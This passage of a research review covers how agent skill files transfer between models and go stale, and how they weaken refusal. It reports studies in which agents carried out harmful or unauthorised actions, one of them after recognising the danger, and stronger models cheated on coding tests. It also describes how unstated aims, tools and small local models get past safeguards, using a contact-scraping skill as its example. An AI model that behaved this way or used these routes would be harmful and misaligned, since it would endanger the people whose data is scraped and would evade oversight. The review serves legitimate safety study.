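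To locate the missing steps, Lan and colleagues had a model reduce each run to a sequence of labelled steps, such as preparation, main action and validation. They calculated the smallest total change needed to turn the weak model's sequence into the strong model's. Adding or deleting a step counts as 1, and substituting one step for another counts as between 0 and 1, depending on how alike they are. Dividing the total by the number of steps in both runs gives a distance from 0 (identical) to 1.

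These distances complicate the explanation. With the Excel skill, GPT-5.4-mini's distance from the strong model halved, from 0.227 to 0.111, but its pass rate fell in the same test. The weak model followed more of the strong model's procedure and got worse results. Copying the outline of a procedure evidently does not help much if the model carries out a crucial step poorly, and it may lead the model away from a simpler method that it could manage.

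The failure is often repairable without changing the weak model's weights. One agent compares the strong and weak models' runs and lists the gaps, and another edits the skill to close them, for up to six rounds. GPT-4.1-mini completed 15.5% of the spreadsheet tasks with no skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the repaired version. The repairs also helped GPT-5.4, which rose from 67.5% to as much as 81.3%, presumably because it had been performing the unwritten steps inconsistently. But spelling out a step does not help a model that cannot perform it, and on questions about old US Treasury documents the repair did little more than undo the damage. GPT-4.1-mini scored 17.1% on those with no skill, 8.6% with the original and 18.6% with the repaired version.

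The people who wrote these public skills were not trying to record GPT-5.4's methods, so the experiment compares how well two models use the same document. It does not directly test whether a skill written by a strong model works in a weaker successor. The result from Opus to Qwen3.5-4B comes closer to that test. Opus's skill library fell well short of the one Qwen3.5-4B wrote for itself, but it still doubled the small model's score.

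### Skills that read well and work badly

Reading a skill is a poor way to predict whether it will help. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models write skills from the recorded runs of six models in five domains, then gave each skill to the model whose runs it came from. A quarter of the pairings lowered performance, and this harm cannot be explained by the experience having come from a different model.

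The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same model and domain, and asked which would work better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, about as well as a coin toss. When the skills' actual performance differed by at least 5 points, it usually picked the worse one, choosing correctly only 15.8% of the time.

Rewriting a skill as a numbered list, a checklist or plain prose made no significant difference to results. The better skills named specific ways the task goes wrong, gave instructions that an agent could carry out directly, and listed risky actions to avoid. For example, one good spreadsheet skill told the agent to calculate values in advance, because some programs do not evaluate formulas that an agent writes into a cell. The weaker skill it was compared with advised the agent to "resolve the contract before coding", which is too vague to act on.

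When the judge scored skills on those three features, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers had found the features by studying pairs from the same experiment. There is better evidence from a test in which they told models to write skills with these features. Results improved in all nine combinations of model and domain they tried, though only by 1.55 points on average.

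Huang and colleagues also tested transfer directly by giving two fixed spreadsheet skills to all six models. The skill drawn from GPT-5.4's runs raised every model's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The skill drawn from the runs of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. The stronger source produced the more portable skill in this test, but Ma and colleagues found no such pattern. The strength of the source model therefore seems a poor guide to whether its skills will work in other models.

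### Steps, tools and agent software

Weak models gained the most in *SKILL-DISCO* but usually lost in *Skill Transfer*. Much of the difference probably comes from how much each skill leaves the model to decide. A Python function that searches a house works the same way whichever model calls it, and the model only has to pick the function and name the object. General guidance on handling spreadsheets leaves dozens of decisions open, and a weak model gets more of them wrong. Written instructions can be explicit too. For example, one rule from *SkillCommit* is to update a basketball team's salary total after each signing, then check which salary cap exceptions the team can still use.

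A skill also depends on the tools it was written for. The household functions call basic actions such as "go to" and "open", and the robot skills call a particular programming interface. The transfer experiments generally kept the tools the same and changed only the model, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the tools are missing. A company that replaces its model often changes its agent program as well, and the websites and software a skill relies on change over time.

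The agent software around the model can matter as much as the library. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-4o in two agent programs: ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with single actions, and CodeAct, which has the model write code. On the website tasks, GPT-4o scored 23.9% in ReAct with no skills and 22.9% in CodeAct with the library. Someone who adopted the library while switching from ReAct to CodeAct would have seen a small loss and might have blamed the skills.

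Software also decides which skills a model sees. Each library in *EvoMoSkill* contains one general skill, several specialist skills and a router that picks a specialist for each task. With its own library and router, Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.1% on question answering. When Feng and colleagues had the software pick a specialist at random, the model scored 67.0%, slightly below its 68.2% with no skills. So if an agent finds an old library but matches its skills to the wrong tasks, good skills could look useless.

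### From a retired author to its successor

None of these experiments tested skills written by a model that had since been retired. Nearly all of them moved skills between models that were in service at the same time, and the tasks were benign, such as tidying a simulated kitchen or editing a workbook. Retiring a model does not change the skill files it wrote, so retirement alone is no reason to expect a skill to fail, though the successor's abilities and habits might differ from the original model's.

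A provider usually replaces a model with a more capable one, and most skills transfer more easily in that direction. GPT-5-chat benefited from GPT-4o's library on both benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 benefited from libraries made for a far smaller model. But a stronger successor also has less to gain from a library. Opus could already complete 80.6% of the household tasks without one.

Someone might try to avoid a provider's safeguards by running a skill with a small open-weight model on their own computer, but *Skill Transfer* suggests that a loosely written skill may fail on a weaker model. The paper's repair method requires a strong agent to complete sample tasks first, and a hosted model may refuse to do so if the skill is harmful. A skill like `profile-contacts` would need less repair, because its script already does the extraction and its instructions cover a short, concrete routine.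 A small model with a working browser might well be able to run it.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the tasks are benign, so success rates on household chores cannot predict how often a model will decline to carry out a harmful skill. A model that fails to edit a spreadsheet has misunderstood the instructions or carried them out badly, whereas a model given `profile-contacts` may understand every step and still decline.

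## Which lasts longer, a skill made of code or one made of instructions?

Which lasts longer depends on what changes. A script can run without a model, so a model's refusal can't stop it, but it may break when a website, interface or software library changes. Written instructions need a model to carry them out. That model can often adapt to a redesigned web page, but it can also refuse the task.

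### The running example in each form

Suppose the script in `profile-contacts` finds each email address by looking for a page element with a particular label. If the social network renames that label in October, all four copies of the script will start producing spreadsheets with an empty email column. The site's engineers will have broken the copies without knowing they exist, while the model's provider had no comparable way to reach the copies.

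The page of instructions is less sensitive to the redesign because it only describes the job, which is to open each profile, find the contact details and copy them into a table. A model can recognise an email address on the new page whatever the label is called. But the instructions fail if the model refuses to follow them, so the June safeguards may block them on any model from that provider. Some changes would break both forms, such as the site hiding contact details from strangers.

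The folder contains both a script and instructions. If model B refuses, the colleague can run the script directly, and if the script breaks, model B may follow the instructions and read the pages itself. The skill fails completely only when a change to the site has broken the script and no available model will follow the instructions.

Many skills mix code and instructions, though often loosely. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) examined software-engineering skills from the skills.sh registry and from GitHub projects. Only 14.4% of the registry skills and 8.4% of the project skills had a `scripts/` folder. But in a sample of 180 skills spread across different kinds of work, 76% included instructions for using a tool or script, often an outside program. So a skill with no code of its own can still stop working when someone else's code changes.

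### Direct comparisons of code and text

In an early comparison, skills saved as code worked better than skills saved as text. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had an agent save skills as Python functions while it worked through 812 tasks on simulated websites. It completed 40.4% of the tasks, compared with 36.3% for an agent that saved its skills as text and 32.7% for one with no skills.

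Much of that lead came from testing. Before saving a function, the system ran it and checked that the task succeeded and that each call changed the page. Only 15.6% of attempts produced functions that passed, while the text system, which had no check, saved new skills 31.4% of the time. When the researchers kept the check but gave the model the verified functions only as reference material, success still rose by 4.2 points over unverified text. Code is easier to test than prose, but testing written instructions can bring part of the same benefit.

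*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) later found a small advantage for text in tests of 11 models on tasks involving phone apps, office documents and data analysis. Text skills beat code skills by 2.9 points on average when each skill covered a whole task, and by 1.4 points when each covered one part of a task. Results varied widely between models. On the app tasks, whole-task code skills cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 27.3% to 1.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with code skills for parts of tasks (77.5%) than with the text versions (72.4%).

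*FlowEvo* (2026) compared code and text skills on 71 short programming problems that a stored skill could solve directly. The text skills solved one more problem but used 85% more tokens. Because a working script takes fewer tokens to reuse, its owner has a reason to keep it even when a model could do the task without it.

These three comparisons kept the environment the same between learning and reuse, but *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) changed it. Agents learned skills on one version of GitLab, Magento or WordPress and then attempted the same tasks on another version or theme. A further condition also altered the layout and the labels that programs use to find page elements. Code skills started 3.6 points ahead of text skills, were about level with them on the new version, and fell 4.5 points behind when the layout and labels also changed.

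| Study | Test | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated websites | 32.7 | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Apps, office work and data; whole-task skills | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Feng and colleagues | The same; skills for parts of tasks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |
| *FlowEvo* | Short programming problems | 81.7 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Original websites | Not reported | 50.1 | 53.7 |
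| Chen and colleagues | New version or theme | Not reported | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | New version with altered page elements | Not reported | 37.7 | 33.2 |

*Figures are percentages of tasks completed.*

The crossover fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents with code skills called them only 0.18 times per task on the original sites and 0.10 times on the new ones, so most of the drop probably came from the new sites being harder to use. The failure rate of the skills they did call is stronger evidence, since it rose from 9.8% on the original sites to 28.8% on the new versions with altered elements.

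*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) attributes such failures to saved functions that refer to buttons and boxes by identification numbers, which the browser software reassigns. After the function's first click, the page may reload, and the next number the function uses may then belong to a different button or to nothing. The function may stop with an error, fail silently or click the wrong thing. An agent that looks at the page before every action avoids this problem but must call the model each time.

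### Skills that fall back from code to text

A skill can also switch between code and instructions. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) stores each step of a web procedure with its purpose, a written method, optional code, and checks to run before and after the code. If the checks pass, the agent runs the code. If one fails, a model follows the written method for that step, and then the procedure continues as before. When a step's code has needed repair too often, the system returns to the written method for that step.

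The researchers let the system learn on GitLab 15.7, froze what it had saved, and ran it on versions 16.11 and 18.9. Its success rate stayed within 1.7 points of the rate it reached when it learned on those versions from scratch. Rival systems that store past experience as text for the model to read lost 10.6 to 14.4 points, so being written in plain language did not protect their memories from a software upgrade.

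A harmful skill built this way would be durable because it would need a model only for the steps that had broken. However, the model could refuse to help with those steps.

### How instructions go out of date

Instructions go out of date because they contain facts as well as advice. A skill for working on a software project may give a command's name, a setting's default value or a file's location, and the project's next release can make any of these wrong. The agent still finds and loads the skill, and nothing warns it that the contents no longer match the software. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *silent staleness*.

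The researchers collected skills for 57 code repositories and studied 105 transitions from one release to the next. Every transition made part of the skill set out of date, with a median of 92 stale lines. They had picked releases likely to affect the skills, so this does not mean that every software release breaks skills.

They then gave six AI agents the old skills and the full record of what had changed in the code, and asked them to update the skills. If G is the set of stale lines and R is the set of lines the agent changed or deleted, the score is

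F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

An agent loses marks for missing stale lines and for changing good ones. If 92 lines were stale and an agent changed 92 lines, 64 of them stale, it would score about 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 69.7%, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored lowest, at 29.9%. GPT-5.4 caught the most stale lines, 74.6% of them, but nearly half of its edits changed lines that were not listed as stale. Naming the affected files raised the average on the 20 hardest transitions from 32.8% to 45.0%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Nobody tested whether the updated skills worked in practice.

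Often nobody tries to update a skill. Gao and colleagues matched skills in GitHub projects to the registry skills they came from and found that 53% had never changed since the project adopted them. Of those unchanged copies, 40.2% were missing at least one later update to the original. If model A's user published a corrected `profile-contacts` after the October redesign, many people would probably go on using the broken version.

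### SkillGuard and DriftBench

Checking old skills automatically is harder than looking for anything that has changed. Software versions and web addresses change constantly, and many of those mentioned in a skill don't matter to it. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a monitor called SkillGuard that first works out which details a skill depends on. It records each one as

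c = (t, r, v, e)

where t is the type of detail, such as a web address or a package version, v is its value, and e is the passage it came from. The role r is either *operational*, meaning that the skill needs the value to work, or *incidental*. In `profile-contacts`, the address pattern of the profile pages would be operational, and a link to a blog post in a comment would be incidental.

SkillGuard first runs a pattern search for addresses, version numbers, settings and similar details. A language model then assigns each detail a role and adds assumptions the search missed, such as the expected format of a reply. Finally, SkillGuard compares the operational values with a list of known changes or with live sources such as package registries, and reports any that are no longer valid.

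The researchers tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs, 174 generated by the researchers and 107 taken from real software, the change breaks something the skill needs. The other 599 are controls, in which nothing changes, only the formatting changes, or a value changes without affecting the skill. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls, while a simpler method that checked every value had a false alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard caught 76% of known changes with the best language model and 24% with the worst.

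In a trial on 49 real skills, 22 contained something out of date according to labels fixed in advance, which gives a rough idea of how common decay is. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, and missed the other 10 that were out of date. It can detect stale skills, but a skill it does not flag may no longer work.

### Who can repair an old skill

In the same study, a model repaired stale skills more often when it was told what had gone wrong. Told only that a skill was stale, it fixed 10% of cases in one attempt. With SkillGuard's record of the failed assumption, it fixed 78%. With a plain description of the change, it fixed 60%, and the gap between 60% and 78% could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which is easier than proving that the skill runs. All three attempted repairs failed when the change was to how a program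 logs in.

Rewriting a skill without diagnosing its faults or testing the result can make it worse. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite skills written by experts, with no information about whether each version worked. After thirty rounds, every model scored 10.3 to 23.0 points lower than with the original skills. A newer model will therefore not reliably improve an old library just by rewriting its skills.

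However, an agent can tell that a scraper has broken when a column comes back empty, and can confirm a repair by checking that the column fills again. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' agents handled a similar problem when they moved from simulated websites to real ones. They kept general functions such as product search, and revised or replaced those that did not suit the new layout. A capable successor could probably do the same for `profile-contacts`.

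The script needed no model while it worked, but asking a model to repair it makes refusal possible again. The colleague who asks model B for the fix has to show it at least some of the code. Model B may recognise bulk collection of personal details and decline, or it may treat the request as only an update to a page label. A programmer could also make the repair without a model.

### When a better model no longer needs the skill

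A skill can also become less useful while everything it describes stays correct, because the model gets better at the job. In *SkillDuet* (2026), researchers took skills from a model's early runs on simulated household chores, then trained the model on those chores for 150 steps without changing the skills. The skills raised the model's success rate by 27.0 points during the first 50 steps and by 9.6 points during the next 50, but lowered it by 2.0 points during the last 50. Training on the same tasks the skills covered probably made them redundant faster than a general model upgrade would.

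The pattern also appears across models on sale at the same time. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that skills helped the smaller Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models more than the larger ones in the same families. But a skill that adds nothing may not be redundant, because the gain is also close to zero when the model fails with or without it. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested what models could do unaided, and found that 37% of skills were redundant for at least one of four models and still needed by another. A skill that is redundant for a large commercial model may still be useful to someone running a small model at home.

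*The Skills I Built for Weaker Models*, a July 2026 blog post by Koutian Wu, describes an audit of Wu's own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wu had never used 124 of its 174 custom skills. Some were third-party packs that Wu had installed and barely tried. Many others coordinated the steps of a process or enforced a writing style, and Wu found that current models could do both without them. Wu kept the skills that gave the agent something it could not work out for itself, such as a procedure for tracing a figure in a paper back to the code that produced it.

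Wu argues that outdated instructions do harm because the model follows them even where its own approach would be better. Unused skills also take up room in the agent's context. Disabling the 124 unused skills cut the list of names and descriptions from about 13,800 tokens to 5,700. This is one heavy user's account, so the proportion of unused skills may not be typical.

### What ageing does to harmful skills

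Some harmful skills will stop working without anyone acting, most likely scripts tied to a single website. Others contain little that can go out of date. A skill for writing fraudulent messages, for example, depends on how people respond to flattery or alarm, which no software release will change. Nobody controls when a skill stops working, and the maintenance methods that keep good skills working would also work on harmful ones. SkillGuard checks whether a skill's assumptions still hold, whatever the skill is for.

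A skill that becomes redundant is less reassuring than one that decays. If model B no longer needs `profile-contacts`, it can collect the contact details without the file. Deleting every copy would then not limit what a user of model B can do, and the only remaining barrier on the model's side would be its refusal or a filter.

Unused skills also remain in place. Wu's 124 skills had been available to the agent throughout, and even after the audit Wu could restore any of them by changing a setting. At the marketing firm, `profile-contacts` could go unopened for a year and still be in the agent's list when a colleague's request matched its description.

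## Will a model with newer safeguards carry out a harmful procedure it did not write?

A model with newer safeguards often will, and the wording of the request can matter as much as the age of the safeguards. In the main published test on harmful skills, the safest model refused nearly every request that stated a harmful aim, even when a loaded skill described how to achieve it. When the user stated no aim and only asked for a plan for using the skill, the same model refused about half the time.

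Model B could encounter `profile-contacts` when the colleague asks it to gather personal details from thousands of strangers without their consent, or when the colleague just asks it to run the skill on a list of links.

### A test with 200 harmful skills

In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang and colleagues counted harmful skills in registries and also tested what six models did with 200 harmful skills, ten for each of 20 kinds of policy violation. Thirteen of these kinds are prohibited uses, such as fraud, and seven are high-risk professional uses, such as medical advice. The researchers took 138 of the skills from registries and wrote the other 62, because the registries had few examples of some kinds, such as election interference. They used only the SKILL.md files and left out any scripts.

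Each model was tested on every skill under three conditions. In the first, the user made a harmful request and the model had no skill. In the second, the user made the same request with the skill loaded. In the third, the skill was loaded, but the user stated no harmful aim and asked only for a plan for using the skill. The model received the skill's text as output from a file-reading tool, as it would in a real agent.

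The table gives the refusal rates for prohibited uses.

| Executing model | Harmful request, no skill | Same request, skill loaded | Skill loaded, no harmful request stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.85 | 26.15 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.85 | 44.62 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.85 | 66.92 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.23 | 72.31 | 16.92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.92 | 80.77 | 13.08 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.00 | 99.23 | 50.77 |
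| Average | 91.28 | 65.00 | 14.74 |

*Figures are percentages of the 130 prohibited-use cases that each model refused.*

Loading the skill lowered refusal of the same request by 26 points on average, and leaving the harmful aim unstated lowered it by another 50. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, refused most requests made without a skill but refused none of the skills when the user stated no aim. For the much newer GPT-5.4-Mini, loading the skill changed the outcome of only one of the 130 requests that stated a harmful aim.

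Jiang and colleagues also compared answers skill by skill. In half of the 780 pairings of a model and a prohibited skill, the model wrote a plan when the user did not state the aim and refused when the user did. The reverse happened in one pairing. They conclude that the models were aware of the harm in these skills. The result shows that the models could recognise the harmful task, but it is weaker evidence that they noticed the harm in the skill and went ahead anyway, because the request stated the harm in one sentence, while a skill can spread it over a page of routine steps.

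GPT-5.4-Mini's refusal rate of about 51% hides large differences between subjects. The researchers gave every answer a harm score, which for prohibited uses is

(1 − R) × (H − 1) / 4

where R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and H rates how harmful the answer is from 1 to 5. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1. With the skill loaded and no aim stated, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.00 on weapons and 0.95 on privacy violations. When the user openly asked for the privacy violation, with the same skills loaded, its score was 0.07.

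These figures are rough because each category had only ten skills, but the request's wording made a very large difference in the category that includes `profile-contacts`. Jiang and colleagues suggest that skills for jobs such as scraping websites get past safeguards because they resemble ordinary automation. A colleague who asked GPT-5.4-Mini to run `profile-contacts` on a list of links would probably have received a plan.

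### Advice that needs a human check

In the high-risk professional uses, the models refused less than 1% of the time on average in all three conditions. The usage policies allow such work with human review and a notice that AI was involved, so answering is not a failure in itself, but the models usually left out those safeguards. When they had both a skill and an explicit task, they recommended human review in 15.7% of answers, compared with 29.8% without the skill, and mentioned disclosing the use of AI in 2.1%.

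The models could supply the missing recommendation for human review, and did so in at least 94% of answers when users told them to. They also complied at least 93% of the time when told to leave it out. A model's provider may regard human review as compulsory in insurance or hiring decisions, but in this test one sentence from the user was usually enough to remove the recommendation.

### What the refusal rates leave open

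The models in this experiment wrote plans and took no actions. An agent that agrees to a plan may still stop when it reaches the harmful step, or be unable to finish. The models also ran with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting for Gemini, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering. OpenAI, Google and the other developers have since released newer models.

GPT-5.4-Mini also drafted the harmful requests, which the researchers then reviewed and edited, and it judged all the answers. In a sample of 99 answers, it agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal. Having drafted the explicit requests may still have helped it reach its near-perfect record on them, since the researchers had told it to make the harmful intent clear. The drop to 51% is harder to explain this way, because the same judge graded both conditions.

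The comparison with GPT-4o also can't isolate the effect of newer safeguards, because the two models differ in size, training data and general ability as well as in refusal training.

### How harmless skills help with harmful requests

A benign skill can make an agent less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* tested this with skills for ordinary work and measured what agents did rather than what they said they would do. The researchers ran four open-weight models of 20 to 30 billion parameters and the small commercial model GPT-5.4-nano on three benchmarks covering online services, general computer use and a simulated household. Each of the 316 harmful requests had a benign counterpart that called for similar actions.

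The skills raised both the unsafe action rate and success on the benign tasks by an average of 10.3 points. The unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In one case, the user asked an agent to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognised the danger and refused. With general instructions for household tasks, it again recognised the danger but put the phone in the microwave and switched the microwave on.

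Of the 151 harmful requests that Qwen3-30B handled safely without skills, 50 led it to take an unsafe action once it had skills. Of the 165 requests it had handled unsafely, it handled only 11 safely with skills. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a rule but did not complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them.

Adding any text to the context might weaken the effect of a model's safety training. To check this, the researchers gave agents three kinds of text: skills that matched the request, skills picked at random from the same library, and unrelated descriptive text of similar length. The unsafe action rate was 43.1% with no added text, 39.1% with unrelated text, 43.4% with random skills and 53.4% with matched skills. Random skills made almost no difference on average, so the increase came from matched skills, which are the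 ones a good search will find in a large library.

In further tests on Qwen3-30B, the researchers examined which part of a skill had this effect. Deleting the step-by-step procedure lowered the unsafe action rate by 7.7 to 19.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the skills with the original records of the runs they were distilled from lowered it by 5.9 to 16.0 points. Distillation changed the wording, structure and length together, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

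When a model revised each library over 100 rounds, using feedback only from benign tasks, success on those tasks rose by a further 9.6 points on average, and the unsafe action rate rose by a further 4.9 points. A company that improves its library for benign tasks could therefore make its agents more useful for harmful requests without adding any harmful skills.

These results do not necessarily mean that skills weaken refusal. The unsafe action rate counts actions, so it rises when an agent stops refusing, but also when an agent that was already willing becomes competent enough to act. In the microwave case, the agent stopped refusing. In some of the other cases, the agent may have previously tried the task and failed. The action does harm either way, but the remedy differs. Better refusal training would help with the first problem, while an agent that never refused would need some other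 restraint.

### Checking each action before it happens

The same study tested a guard that works whether the agent has stopped refusing harmful requests or has become able to carry them out. Before each action takes effect, a separate checker reviews the request, the steps so far and the proposed action, then either allows the action or blocks it and ends the run. For Qwen3-30B with skills, the guard cut the unsafe action rate by 42.7 percentage points on household tasks, 23.8 on online services and 46.2 on computer use.

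Success on benign tasks fell by 5.8 points on average, but agents with both skills and the guard still did slightly better than agents with neither. Even with the guard, the agent took an unsafe action in 44.0% of runs on harmful requests in the household tasks.

The guard is part of the program that runs the agent, so it can check actions from any skill, regardless of its age or author, without changing the skill file or the executing model's weights. Whoever runs that program decides whether to use the guard. The marketing firm could add one to model B, while someone running `profile-contacts` on a home computer could leave it out.

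### Agents with risky skills from public marketplaces

In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in agent programs that people use: Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. They selected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with an innocent task. The agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with fake passwords and simulated services, so they could take dangerous actions without doing damage.

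The safest of the 15 combinations of model and agent program, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, took an unsafe action in 17.1% of cases. The least safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, did so in 52.9%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 26.6%, and the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 39.2% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini to 19.4% for GPT-5.4, though some of that drop may come from comparing a small model with a larger one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 32.3%, did no better than DeepSeek V3.2, at 30.0%, in the same agent program.

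About half the skills were openly malicious. The others were dangerous only in some circumstances, for example if the user had not authorised a step. On average, agents acted unsafely with 22.0% of the malicious skills and 35.6% of the others. As in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, agents acted more safely when the harm was obvious.

Agents sometimes took an unsafe action even after identifying the risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned the user in 72.6% of cases, but in 8.0% it identified the risk and either took the unsafe action anyway or warned the user too late.

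Liu and colleagues also tried to protect agents with a skill that explained the dangers of third-party skills. Placing it in the agent's skills folder helped only a little, because the agent had to decide to open it. Loading it before every task cut Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe actions from 20.5% to 7.2%. But across the models tested, agents with this skill loaded were overcautious with 22.5% of a separate set of benign skills.

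This evidence applies only partly to `profile-contacts`. In *OpenSkillRisk*, the user is the potential victim and would want the agent to stop. With a harmful skill like `profile-contacts`, the agent has to refuse the user to protect other people, and a model that protects its user well could still be poor at this.

Tests on later models have the same limitation. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) found that malicious skills led to unauthorised actions in all nine combinations of model and agent program it tested, including some with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), malicious skills usually had their intended effect on agents running GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Jiang and colleagues' refusal test on models this recent.

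### Why a refusal may not carry over to a skill

One explanation is how models learn to refuse. Developers typically train a model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model learns to react to cues in the wording of those queries. Some of these cues are harmless, so the model also refuses innocent requests that contain them. An instruction such as "open each profile and copy the email address" contains few of the cues found in a typical harmful query.

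Jiang and colleagues similarly conclude that refusals learned from users' prompts do not transfer to related material in a skill. They recommend that developers train models to treat skills as another place where harmful instructions can appear. If Xue and colleagues are right, this training would need care, because a model taught to react to words like "scrape" or "bulk" could refuse a lot of legitimate office work.

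The presence of tools also seems to weaken refusal. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests, first in an ordinary chat and then with tools available and an instruction to use them. The drop in refusal ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal fell in all eight models even when the tools were only visible and the prompt still asked for a reply in words.

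They then examined the models' internal activity. It still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones when tools were present, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused. In simplified form, a model refuses when

h > t

where h is the strength of the internal harm signal and t is the threshold for refusal. Adding tools left much of h intact and raised t. A request could thus register as harmful and still fall short of the level needed for a refusal. This would fit the agent that recognised the danger of microwaving a phone and did it anyway.

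A raised threshold is probably only part of the explanation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that when five open-weight models had tools, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat led to a forbidden action. An internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe actions, and it did so mostly by making the model stop using tools at all.

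The prompts in that experiment named particular tools, so the tool and chat versions differed in wording as well as in the tools available. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same pattern in six frontier models, which sometimes attempted forbidden actions even when the system prompt stressed safety. None of these three studies tested skills, but an agent normally has tools when following a skill, so it is working in the setting where refusal is weaker.

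A more radical explanation is that the model often lacks the information to tell whether an action is harmful. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal works for harmful text because the harm is in the text itself. The harm of an action, however, depends on whether the user has the authority to take it, which the model's inputs do not show. On this view, developers cannot train action safety into the weights and must enforce it where the action happens.

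Missing information explains some uses of `profile-contacts` well, because the skill's steps would be the same if everyone on the list had agreed to share their details. But the weights can still make a difference. GPT-5.4-Mini's harm score of zero on the weapons skills shows that a model can respond safely when a skill's text makes its purpose clear. Missing information is therefore a better explanation for skills with both lawful and unlawful uses than for skills with only one plausible use.

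### The case that newer training is closing the gap

A more optimistic reading of the same results is that the problem comes mainly from older training methods. On explicit requests, loading a harmful skill lowered the refusal rate by 58 points for GPT-4o, 16 points for Kimi K2.5 and less than one point for GPT-5.4-Mini. Developers now expect their models to work with tools and files, and can include both in safety training. If other companies' models have since become as resistant as GPT-5.4-Mini, a skill would no longer help a user who openly states a harmful aim.

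Despite the trend across those three models, a later release date doesn't guarantee stricter refusals. DeepSeek V3.2 refused less often than Qwen3-235B in all three conditions, even though its technical report came out in December 2025, seven months after Qwen3's. How often a model refuses depends partly on what its developers chose to train for.

Greater ability can also work against safety. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested models on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. It found that stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memories of earlier work than without them. Cheating on these tasks differs from carrying out a harmful request, and most of the study used a single family of models. But the memories came from harmless interactions, so this is another case in which useful material from the past made a capable agent behave worse.

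Much of the disagreement is about whether users state their aims. Users who know that the provider forbids bulk collection have a reason to be vague, and those who don't know may never think to mention consent. The agent can also choose `profile-contacts` by itself when someone just asks for a contact list. For these users, the relevant figure for GPT-5.4-Mini is closer to 51% than to 99%, and it is probably much lower for privacy skills.

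A well-trained commercial model will plausibly refuse to carry out a harmful procedure when the user's request is explicit, but the evidence for this relies heavily on one model that also drafted and judged the test. All six models refused far less often when the user did not state the aim, and the later tests on malicious skills do not show whether that has changed.

### The experiment that nobody has run

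None of this evidence directly tests the situation at the marketing firm, where one model wrote a skill before a safeguard update and another loaded it afterwards. No published study appears to vary the author model, the date the skill was written and the safeguard version together. Jiang and colleagues mostly used public skills without regard to which model, if any, wrote them, and tested only one version of each model that ran them.

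The closest experiments test whether unsafe procedures carry over from one task to the next. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks and save what they learned as skills. They then erased everything except the skill library and gave the agents new, harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent program and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over to the new tasks. In one agent program, a safeguard that checked skills when agents saved and retrieved them cut such harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. But the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, ran every agent before and after the reset, so the experiment did not test whether a model with newer safeguards would carry out the unsafe skills.

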